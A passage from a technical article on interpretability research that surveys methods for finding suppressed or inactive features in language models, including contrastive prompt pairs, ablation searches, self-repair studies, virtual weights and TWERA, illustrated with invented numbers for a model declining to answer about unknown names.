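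Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with the two ordinary kinds of explanation, and 64.6% or 65.6% with the contrastive versions. The improvement is statistically significant but small. These explanations also only concern the words of the prompt, so finding an inactive feature requires a comparison inside the model.

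### From a pair of prompts to an inactive feature

For a prompt of interest, $x$, the researcher looks for a second prompt, $x'$, on which the model does what it did not do on $x$. The two should form a minimal pair, differing as little as possible apart from whatever changes the behaviour. In the invented "can't answer" example, $x$ asks about a known name and $x'$ asks the same question about an unknown one.

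A good pair of prompts narrows the search. In models like Haiku, activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so every activation before the first changed token is the same on both prompts. If a twenty-token prompt changes at the twelfth token, activations can differ at only nine positions. At 235 active features per token, that leaves about 2,100 active features per prompt to compare.

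Next, the researcher computes a graph for each prompt and lists every feature active on at least one of them. Pruning the second graph helps, since a feature that matters to the apology about the unknown name will have influence in that graph. The researcher also has to decide which positions in the two prompts correspond. If one name has two tokens and the other has three, it is reasonable to compare their last tokens. When the prompts are worded very differently, it may be better to compare a feature's activation with its maximum anywhere on the other prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the disguised request.

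The −6 that "can't answer" receives from the "known answer" features appears in neither graph, because "can't answer" is inactive on $x$ and the "known answer" features are inactive on $x'$. Comparing the two graphs therefore isn't enough. The researcher has to add each feature that was active only on $x'$ to the graph of $x$ by hand, which identifies "can't answer" as suppressed.

The explanation then makes predictions that interventions can test:

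- Setting "can't answer" to 6 on the known name should add 3 to the apology's score.
- Removing the "known answer" features there should make "can't answer" fire at 4 and add 2.
- Ablating "can't answer" on the unknown name should take 3 away.

Only removing the inhibitor tests why the feature was inactive, and this test is also the hardest to pass. On the Jordan prompt, inhibiting "known answer" increased the activity of the other features but did not restore the apology. *DifFRACT* reports that replacing one concept with another in an image requires changing both the features that are present and those that suppress the alternative. An experimenter who changes only one set may wrongly conclude that the circuit is unimportant.

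### Dividing up the difference

Because a pre-activation is a sum of edges, the difference between two pre-activations is the sum of the differences between their edges:

$$\Delta h_t = h_t(x') - h_t(x) = \sum_s \left(A_{s \to t}(x') - A_{s \to t}(x)\right)$$

The sum covers every source active on either prompt, along with token embeddings and error nodes. The feature's bias is the same on both prompts, so it cancels.

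In the invented example, the "can't answer" feature has a pre-activation of 6 on the unknown name and −2 on the known name, a difference of 8. Lost suppression accounts for 6 of this, because the "known answer" edge is −6 on the known name and 0 on the unknown one. The other 2 is added input from the "unknown name" features. The "Assistant" features contribute +4 to both prompts, so they cancel. In a real model, some of the difference would also come from the error nodes, which nobody could interpret.

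This division is exact for the pre-activation but not for the activation, which goes from 0 to 6. If we remove the suppression first, the feature fires at 4, and adding the drive then raises it to 6. If we add the drive first, the pre-activation only reaches 0, so the feature stays off, and removing the suppression then appears to account for all 6. Averaging the two orders gives 5 for the suppression and 1 for the drive, but the choice to average is a convention. It is more informative to report that removing the suppression would have been enough by itself to turn the feature on and that adding the drive would not.

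### When the two prompts differ in attention

Each graph freezes attention and normalisation at their values for its own prompt, so connection strengths differ between the two graphs. An edge's weight can therefore change even when its source node is equally active on both prompts.

If both the source's activation and the connection strength change, there are two equally valid ways to divide the difference. Writing $a$ and $w$ for the source's activation and connection strength on $x$, and $a'$ and $w'$ for their values on $x'$:

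$$a'w' - aw = (a' - a)\,w + a'\,(w' - w)$$

$$a'w' - aw = (a' - a)\,w' + a\,(w' - w)$$

In the invented example of the disguised request, the attention head gave the request feature 60% of its attention on the plain prompt and 5% on the disguised one. If the feature's activation also falls from 2 on the plain prompt to 1 on the disguised one, and the connection strength equals the head's attention, the edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on the plain prompt and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 on the disguised one, a difference of 1.15. The first formula assigns 0.05 of this difference to the change in activation and 1.1 to the change in attention. The second assigns 0.6 to activation and 0.55 to attention. The change in activation therefore accounts for either 4% or 52% of the difference, depending on the arbitrary choice of formula.

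A researcher can average the two answers, or report both and treat the difference as a measure of how much the factors interact. Neither option explains why the attention changed. To explain that, the researcher can use the method of Kamath and colleagues to break down the head's attention scores on each prompt and compare the results. The ambiguity is smallest when the prompts share most of their tokens and structure, which is another reason to prefer minimal pairs.

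### Contrasting two outputs on one prompt

It is often easier to think of a different output than a different prompt. *circuit-tracer* can start a graph from the difference between two tokens' scores, so that contributions common to both cancel, leaving whatever favoured one over the other.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this approach to study mistakes that small open models made on standard benchmarks. They compared the wrong token with a correct alternative:

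$$\Delta \ell = h^{T}\left(u_{wrong} - u_{correct}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the model's final internal vector (not a pre-activation), and each $u$ is the vector that converts $h$ into one token's score. They then used AttnLRP, a method that passes this difference back through the layers and divides it among the internal vectors and input tokens.

In one case, the user forbade commas, but the smallest Qwen3 model wrote one where "and" would have been fine. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against the comma in a larger Qwen3 model but not in this one. Tan and colleagues found that giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. These are also missing influences, but a person can notice them only by knowing what should have mattered or by comparing the model with one that does better.

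This method can't reveal an inactive feature. If the graph starts from the apology's score minus the "Basketball" score, the edge from a feature $s$ is $a_s\,(w_{s \to apology} - w_{s \to basketball})$, which is zero whenever $a_s$ is zero. The graph can show an active feature that directly lowers the apology's score, but not one that acts by keeping "can't answer" inactive.

Suitable pairs of tokens are also scarce. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which a reply went wrong, and accepted an alternative only if substituting it led to a correct answer and the two tokens' scores differed by more than 1. They found such a pair for 40.7% of failures on a mathematics benchmark, but only 17.0% on a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, and about a fifth of the 926 failures overall. They chose strict criteria to get clean cases, so looser ones would give more pairs. Even in the clean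 cases, their graphs did not explain a substantial share of the mathematical errors.

### Patching features from one prompt into another

Activation patching, an older way to use paired prompts, copies a component's activation from a counterfactual prompt into the run on the original prompt. Wang and colleagues used it to find what suppressed a forbidden word. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues applied this kind of contrast to learned features, studying subject-verb agreement among other behaviours.

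Patching can reveal a feature that is inactive on the original prompt if it is active on the counterfactual one. For example, you can copy the "can't answer" value of 6 into the run on the known name. Testing thousands of features this way is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect with the two-prompt formula used by Arora and colleagues, which multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the output.

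The estimate depends, however, on which prompt the researcher starts from. Suppose the researcher now wants the effect of the "known answer" features and starts from the prompt with the known name. Setting these features to zero adds 2 to the apology's score, but the slope gives an estimate of 0 because the path runs through "can't answer", which is inactive. On the prompt with the unknown name, "can't answer" is active, so its slope is nonzero. Copying in the "known answer" features lowers its pre-activation from 6 to 0, and the estimated and actual effects are both −3. A researcher looking for suppression should therefore calculate slopes on the prompt where the suppressed feature fires.

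Later work applies similar contrasts to CLTs. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) describes a method by Qinhao Chen and colleagues that scores CLT features by their estimated effect on a task and keeps the smallest set that preserves the model's behaviour. The method requires a set of original and altered prompts for each task. Tan and colleagues point out that such pairs are often hard to construct for real failures, where the prompt may be thousands of tokens long and nobody knows which part to alter.

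### Activation signatures across several prompts

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses more than two prompts, though mainly to label features. The method starts with the graph of one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related probe prompts, and the researchers record where each feature in the original graph fires on them. Fixed rules use this activation signature to assign the feature a role. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the original prompt, but on the probes it fired on various small words just before "capital", so its assigned role was to promote that word.

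To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo turned down the features for one American state and its capital and turned up those for another. The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. For questions about painters, the success rate fell to 18.9%, compared with 1.1% for random features. A pair counted as a success if any of several combinations of features and strengths worked, but the same rule applied to the random features.

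The signatures can't reveal a feature that was inactive on the original prompt, since every candidate comes from that prompt's graph. They can show that a feature active on the original prompt is inactive on a probe, which is useful when the probe is the prompt to be explained. The swaps do activate features that were inactive on the original prompt, but those features come from the target state's graph, so this is the paired-prompt strategy again. Recording every feature that fires on the probes would remove the restriction to features in the original prompt's graph. Birardi and Paulo suggest future work on contrastive probes, which would differ from the original prompt in one easily confused respect.

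In three of the four subject areas, their control interventions on random features suppressed the original answer more than interventions on the labelled features did, without leading the model to any particular new answer. A fall in the score of "Basketball" is therefore poor evidence that an experimenter has found what suppressed the apology; the intervention has to make the apology more likely.

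### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Friedman and Song keep the prompt the same and edit the model. They use a method called MEMIT, which changes some of the model's weights to replace one fact with another. In their main example, Gemma-2-2B learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They build graphs of the model before and after the edit with the same CLT and calculate each feature's relative change at each token position:

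$$\delta = \frac{a_{after} - a_{before}}{\max(a_{after},\, a_{before})}$$

A value of 1 means that the edit activated a feature that was inactive on the original prompt, so the method can reveal such features. A value of −1 means the reverse. Friedman and Song rank each feature by the size of this change multiplied by the change in the feature's influence on the answer.

Features near the top of the Rome list include one for Roman antiquity, one for Romulus and Remus, and one for rival popes. Those that disappeared include features for the Louvre and the French Revolution. The comparison finds features for things associated with each city as well as for its name.

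But the raw lists are far too long. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the graph after the edit counted as newly active, while only 27.2% of those in the earlier graph had disappeared. This imbalance probably means that the edited model's graphs contain many more features than the originals, most of them unrelated to the fact. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not have affected, and discarded changes smaller than the 99th percentile of those. After this filtering, 14.0% of the features in the later graph counted as newly active, and 3.2% of those in the earlier graph counted as having disappeared.

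They then tested groups of features in the unedited model on 24 edits. Without that filter, turning up the top 5% of newly active features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. The two methods suppressed the old answer about equally well without the filter, and ranking by influence did better with it. The contrast seems more useful for finding features that had been inactive than for finding those behind the original answer.

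Unlike a paired prompt, an edit shows which features would be active if the model had learned something else, but not what kept them inactive in the original model. The Rome features presumably had no input driving them, because nothing in the original weights connected the tower to Rome. The CLT also fits the edited model less well, and its replacement score on the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3. Some changes may come from the editing method itself, since one feature with no recognisable meaning appeared in 12 of 25 edits about mostly unrelated facts.

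*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares two existing models, a base model and a reasoning model. Its graphs contain features only for the difference between the two, and treat the base model as a path for signals between those features. In the graph for a reply in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered, the largest contributions came from features that promote such words. This kind of graph can help explain why the reasoning model hesitated when the base model might not have. However, it traces active features, as is usual, so an inactive adapter feature would presumably have no node.

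### How far the foil limits the answer

The explanation depends on the prompt used for comparison. Compared with the known name, the unknown name produces an apology because suppression is missing and some positive input is added. If the researcher instead compares it with the same unknown name in plain text, outside a conversation, the whole difference comes from the "Assistant" features, and recognition plays no part. Those features no longer contribute their +4 in plain text, so the pre-activation falls from 6 to 2. A researcher who made only the first comparison could miss the default pathway.

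The researcher chooses the question, but the explanations aren't arbitrary, because each difference is a fact about the model. The contributions on the prompt of interest, such as +4 and −6 on the known name, also stay the same whichever comparison prompt is used. Reporting them alongside the difference lets readers see the default too.

A more serious problem is that a feature inactive on both prompts stays hidden. In the earlier example of disinhibition, asking for an obscure detail about a famous athlete turns off "known answer". Comparing this prompt with an easy question about the same athlete would reveal that feature, but comparing it with a question about an unknown name would not, because the feature is inactive on both. Using more foils therefore helps, but nobody can try every prompt, and a foil that removes only one of two inhibitors that are each sufficient will leave their target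 inactive.

Even a carefully chosen pair of prompts has irrelevant differences. Jordan is more familiar than Batkin, but he is also associated with basketball and Chicago, so features for these will differ too. Researchers can repeat the comparison with other names and keep the features that recur, or compare two unknown names to see how much the features change when familiarity stays the same. Friedman and Song use unedited facts as the same kind of control. However, a strict rule that features must recur could discard every part of a real mechanism that the CLT had divided among several features, as it had for "during". Researchers can reduce this risk by grouping features with similar effects before counting how often they recur.

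Finally, choosing a foil requires a hypothesis, though a weaker one than choosing a feature by hand does. The researcher has to guess only that the model might have apologised, and can then find the features by comparing prompts. Sometimes the model's other likely outputs can suggest what to compare, as in the study by Tan and colleagues.

Comparing with a neutral prompt requires even less of the researcher. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measures how much each paragraph of a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) contributes to a reply, and compares this with its contribution under a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader. In every case tested, the paragraph relevant to the user's question had a larger share than it did under the neutral request. But a neutral request usually won't activate the features for a particular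 behaviour that failed to occur. To find the features for a missing warning, the researcher needs a prompt that activates them, and so must already suspect that the model could have given a warning.

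## Finding suppressed features without a contrasting prompt

A researcher who doesn't know what a model might have done instead can't choose a foil. For such cases, Ameisen and colleagues suggest running ablation experiments and listing the inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from firing. They don't report trying this, but the arithmetic of pre-activations shows roughly what the search would find and miss.

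### One ablation away

Suppose an inactive feature $t$ has pre-activation $h_t$ and threshold $\theta$, and that ablating a source $s$ removes the edge from $s$ to $t$ and changes nothing else. The feature then fires if

$$h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta$$

An inhibitor's edge is negative, so subtracting it raises the target feature's pre-activation. In the invented example of the known name, "can't answer" has a pre-activation of −2, which includes −6 from "known answer" (treated here as a single feature). Ablating "known answer" raises the pre-activation to 4, above the threshold of 1. The search finds both the inactive feature and its suppressor without the researcher having to think of an apology as a possible response.

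It would also work on the earlier disinhibition example, where ablating the feature for obscure details makes "known answer" fire. A comparison with an unknown name would miss this.

Suppose a second feature, for famous athletes, also sends −6 to "can't answer". The pre-activation is then 4 − 6 − 6 = −8. Removing either suppressor raises it only to −2, so "can't answer" stays inactive and the search misses it. The feature activates only if the researcher removes both suppressors.

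Real models probably contain many cases like this. In Haiku, both the Michael Jordan features and the "known answer" features inhibit "can't answer", and the CLT may divide one suppressor among several features. If six features contribute −1 each, removing three brings the pre-activation to exactly 1, which isn't above the threshold, so the researcher has to remove four.

The search is also unlikely to find features that are inactive because they lack input. The feature for making the weapon seems to have been one of these in Haiku's late refusal, and ablating other features would not normally supply the missing input.

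### How much the search would cost

Haiku has about 4,700 active features on a twenty-token prompt, so ablating each in turn takes about 4,700 runs of the model, which is feasible for an important prompt. Testing every pair would take 11 million runs, and testing every group of three would take 17 billion.

Direct effects can be estimated with less computation. With attention and normalisation frozen, one calculation per active feature gives its contribution to every later feature, active or inactive. These contributions add up, so a computer can calculate the direct effect of removing any combination of features without running the model again. It could also total the positive and negative inputs to each inactive feature, which would identify every suppressed feature, however many inhibitors it had. But this would also pick out every feature whose thousands of tiny inputs happen to cancel,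 and it would miss indirect effects, such as the removal of "known answer" weakening something that drives "can't answer".

Ablating groups of related features is a reasonable compromise. Ablating 30 groups one at a time would take 30 runs, and ablating every pair would take another 435. The researcher would have to form the groups from the full graph, because pruning tends to remove suppressors.

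### Being near the threshold isn't enough

Suppose a feature for Danish grammar has a pre-activation of 0.9 on the question about the known name, a threshold of 1, and one input of −0.2. Ablating the source of that input raises the pre-activation to 1.1, and the feature fires. It was much closer to firing than "can't answer", which had a pre-activation of −2, but it is unrelated to why the model didn't apologise. If one in a million of the 600 million inactive nodes could fire this way, the list would contain 600 irrelevant entries.

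A better ranking would multiply each feature's activation after the ablation by its effect on the output per unit of activation. The "can't answer" feature reaches 4 and adds 0.5 per unit to the apology, so it scores 2, while the Danish feature scores almost nothing. The researcher could avoid choosing the apology in advance by measuring the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. This ranking would still undervalue a feature that acts mainly by switching on other silent features.

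### Mueller's argument about redundant causes

The failure with two suppressors is an example of a wider problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that most causal methods in interpretability assume a counterfactual theory of causation. In this theory, developed by the philosopher David Lewis, an effect depends on a cause if the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause. But an effect with two causes that are each sufficient doesn't depend on either one alone. In an example of Ned Hall's, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle by itself, so removing one at a time suggests that neither broke it.

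Mueller adds that neural networks are very redundant, since developers can prune them or train smaller copies without losing much performance. If so, methods that ablate one component at a time will systematically miss causes.

Mueller argues that missing a few causes could matter even when there are so many candidates to search. Models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the whole picture. One objection is that networks are continuous, so the effects of two similar components usually add together, and removing either one makes some measurable difference. Mueller largely accepts this, and acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model.

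Removing a suppressor measurably raises a feature's pre-activation, even when the activation stays at zero. For example, removing one of the two −6 suppressors raises the pre-activation from −8 to −2. A search that records pre-activations can therefore remove the strongest inhibitor, then the next strongest, until the feature fires. Mueller suggests this kind of greedy search as a compromise between testing single components and testing every combination. However, the researcher has to know which inactive feature to watch, or watch all of them.

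Mueller also recommends activating silent components to see whether the behaviour appears. This would also work for undriven features, but each candidate needs a separate test.

Mueller also argues that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the hiker's survival didn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

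The same thing can happen with a suppressor. Suppose "known answer" suppresses "can't answer" but also adds 2 to the apology's score by another route. Ablating "known answer" removes that 2 but lets "can't answer" fire, which adds 2 back. The apology's score doesn't change, even though it depends on "can't answer" and "can't answer" depends on "known answer". A researcher who has confirmed each link separately still has to test the whole chain, and a search that keeps only the ablations that change the output would miss this suppressor.

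Mueller recommends keeping some components that affect other parts of a circuit even if they have little effect on the output. One example comes from a circuit for continuing numbered lists that Samuel Marks and colleagues found in Pythia 70M, a small open model. In that circuit, a feature for succession had no incoming edges. When Mueller traced the feature's activation instead of the output, the new graph showed features for particular numbers, followed by features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. A component that suppresses a silent feature is an extreme case, because it may affect only that feature's pre-activation.

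### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known examples of hidden redundancy in language models involve attention heads. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three "name mover" heads help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that "Mary" normally scores 2.57 higher than "John", and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Mueller classifies this as preemption, in which one cause stops another from making a difference.

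Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it in whole attention layers, where knocking out one layer made another increase its effect. This was surprising because models are never ablated in normal use, so the ability to compensate seems like a waste of parameters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied individual heads across the full range of pretraining text and found imperfect, noisy self-repair in many later layers of several models.

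Gong and colleagues use the phenomenon to find backups. They start with a set $S$ of components that a researcher already considers important. They then ablate every other component $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed, and calculate how much its effect has grown:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the output scores from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change from ablating $u$ after removing $S$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability.

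With the three name movers as $S$, this score separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues also tried 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage. Those sets scored only about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on how much damage the removal did.

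They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if the researcher has only three measurements from the intact model: the component's activation, the slope of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it. Similarly, a suppressed feature and an undriven one could both have zero activation, the same slope and no ablation effect. But features have an advantage over heads because a researcher can also break down their pre-activations, which the proof doesn't consider.

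The method would suit the example with two suppressors. If $S$ contains both, ablating "can't answer" has no effect while $S$ is in place, but lowers the apology's score by 2 after $S$ is removed. The researcher still has to choose $S$, but doesn't have to run two ablations for each of the 600 million inactive nodes. Only the features that start firing when $S$ is removed need testing, because a feature that stays at zero has no ablation effect in either condition.

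### Were the backups really dormant?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to switch on after an ablation are often active all along. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied it in steps and measured how much each of 81 other components supported the correct verdict. In most cases, the contribution of a component $r$ was close to a straight line:

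$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal has its normal value, 0 when it is neutral and −1 when it has the value it would take on the opposite statement. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in the normal model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A researcher who compares only the model's behavior before and after an ablation can mistake the loss of this opposition for a backup component compensating for the ablation.

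Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 because they promote or discourage words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of a model. But the results are good evidence that some self-repair happens without anything switching on. Haiku's late features that lower the probability of its most likely word may also be counterweights.

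A suppressed feature should respond differently because it has a threshold. Suppose the −6 from "known answer" is gradually scaled down. The pre-activation of "can't answer" is −2 at full strength and 1 at half strength, and the feature is inactive at both. At a quarter strength, the pre-activation is 2.5 and the feature fires. Running an ablation at several strengths could therefore distinguish a feature that was inactive from one that was already pushing the other way. This test calls for some caution because the threshold belongs to the CLT, and the model's own neurons may respond more gradually.

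Ahmad and colleagues also compared $\gamma_r$ with the model's fixed weights. They found that $\gamma_r$ tended to be larger when the main neuron's output vector more closely matched the directions that a component reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The closeness of the match didn't predict whether the component would support or oppose the signal, but the correlation suggests that a researcher could learn something about hidden opposition without running an ablation.

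### Virtual weights

The equivalent for features is the virtual weight. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ in a CLT, it is

$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \leq \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,\,t} \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. This adds up everything the source writes before the target's layer and compares the total with the direction that the target reads. It covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token position, so it leaves out attention.

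The formula for virtual weights doesn't include activations, so an inhibitory connection doesn't disappear when the inhibition succeeds. If "known answer" has an activation of 3 on the known name and its virtual weight to "can't answer" is −2, the edge is −6. The graph omits that edge because "can't answer" is inactive, but the virtual weight is −2 on every prompt. A researcher could start from any active feature and list its largest negative virtual weights to see what it might be suppressing.

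But most of the list would probably be meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all point in unrelated directions. Some pairs therefore have large virtual weights by accident. These are called interference weights when they have no effect in practice because the two features never matter at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

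Interference can also make a model's predictions worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and examined how it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token "IN" comes before the final "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

Negative virtual weights are particularly hard to judge, because even a large one is weak evidence that one feature suppresses another on real text. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a small artificial model with two sets of features that are never active together. Some weights between the sets were large and negative. A negative input does no harm to a feature that would be inactive anyway, so training does little to remove these weights.

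### Why TWERA misses complete suppression

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, it is

$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. For excitation, this makes sense. If the source is usually active when the target fires, the connection keeps its strength, and if they never fire together, it drops to zero.

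A suppressor that always silences its target never fires at the same time as it, so its TWERA is also zero. The table gives invented numbers for a sample of 1,000 tokens. In this sample, the "can't answer" feature has an activation of 6 on 100 tokens with unknown names.

| Inhibitor of "can't answer" | Virtual weight | Where the inhibitor is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silences it | −2 | At 3 on 100 other tokens | 0 |
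| Silences it on all but one token | −2 | At 3 on 100 other tokens, with "can't answer" still firing at 2 on one | −0.02 |
| Only weakens it | −0.2 | At 1 on all 100 tokens where "can't answer" fires at 6 | −0.2 |

The feature that only weakens "can't answer" scores ten times higher than one that almost always turns it off. Changing the virtual weight in the top row from −2 to −200 would not change the score, because the average of $a_j a_i$ would still be zero. A meaningless weight between two features from unrelated kinds of text would get the same score as the complete suppression in that row.

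Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA doesn't handle inhibition well, and that any filter based on which features fire together will miss cases where one feature consistently stops another from firing. Studying the whole model instead of one prompt therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of inactive features.

Later work has used TWERA with some success, but not for this purpose. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to represent the colour green. When Haiku is asked what colour grass is, inhibiting the first feature changes its answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. The second feature's highest-TWERA downstream features concern colour codes in computer code, and inhibiting the second feature changes the model's answer about the code for green.

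Goel and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature with a steering effect from each of ten groups of three to five similar features. Showing it the downstream features as well as the texts on which each candidate fires improved its score from 0.457 to 0.381, where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5. This is a modest improvement in predicting what active features do. The experiment didn't test silent targets, and a target can't rank highly under TWERA unless it sometimes fires together with the source.

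Olah and colleagues compared four low-compute ways of identifying real weights in toy models, including target-weighted attribution, with each weight's effect on the model's errors. But their main toy models had to learn circuits with only positive connections, so the comparison provides little evidence about finding inhibition. They also describe the work as very preliminary.

### A score that can detect suppression

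Turner and colleagues address the problem directly. They note that the usual linear estimate gives zero to any weight whose target is inactive, including one that made it inactive. Instead, they calculate what the target's activation would be without that weight:

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{pre} - s\,w)$$

Here $f$ is the target's activation, $f_{pre}$ its pre-activation, $s$ the source's activation and $w$ the virtual weight. For the "can't answer" feature on the known name, $f$ is 0, $f_{pre}$ is −2 and $s\,w$ is −6. Removing the weight raises the pre-activation to 4, so $\Delta f = 0 - 4 = -4$, which shows the suppression.

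The same formula can filter out interference. If a Danish grammar feature has a pre-activation of −5.5 and also receives −6 from "known answer", removing that input raises it only to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so $\Delta f$ is zero. In effect, the formula applies the one-ablation test to individual connections. Turner and colleagues calculate a weight's final score by combining $\Delta f$ with how much the target feature would change the model's output probabilities, then averaging over about 537 million tokens. A weight into a feature near its threshold therefore scores highly only if activating that feature would affect the output.

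Two redundant suppressors would still both score zero on a prompt where they are active together. But the score is averaged over many texts, so each one's effect would count wherever it was the only one active.

One of their examples does involve suppression. A feature fires on line breaks in certain kinds of code, although its direct connection from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its strongest negative connections are from other whitespace tokens. Attention brings in similar amounts of positive input at line breaks and at other whitespace, but the negative connections usually keep the feature silent, or nearly so, at other whitespace. Ranking the weights with the new score highlighted this inhibition without a matched pair of prompts.

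They also removed weights from the model, starting with those that had the lowest scores. Removing 70% of the weights barely affected its predictions. Removing weights by score worked much better than removing the smallest weights first for nearly every type of connection, but not for negative weights from features to output tokens.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the score can find one feature suppressing another. The model has only one layer of features, so no feature can act on another, and the inhibitors in the line-break example are tokens. Turner and colleagues also say their measures don't scale well to frontier models. In Haiku's largest CLT, 235 active features with up to 30 million targets each would give billions of connections to check at every token.

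Narrowing the subject would make the search more manageable. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Haiku, they reduced interference by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Because this filter is applied to each feature separately, it can keep a strong negative weight between two features that never fire together. A researcher could apply it to a varied collection of questions about people, then check whether the targets of the largest negative weights had enough positive input to fire. The researcher would have to choose a subject, but wouldn't have to guess that the model might have apologised.

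It would still miss inhibition that travels through attention. If "known answer" fires on the person's name and "can't answer" would fire at the end of the prompt, the virtual weight between them doesn't include the connection through attention. Ameisen and colleagues say they could compute separate weights for every attention head, but these would be useful only if researchers also understood what determines where each head attends.
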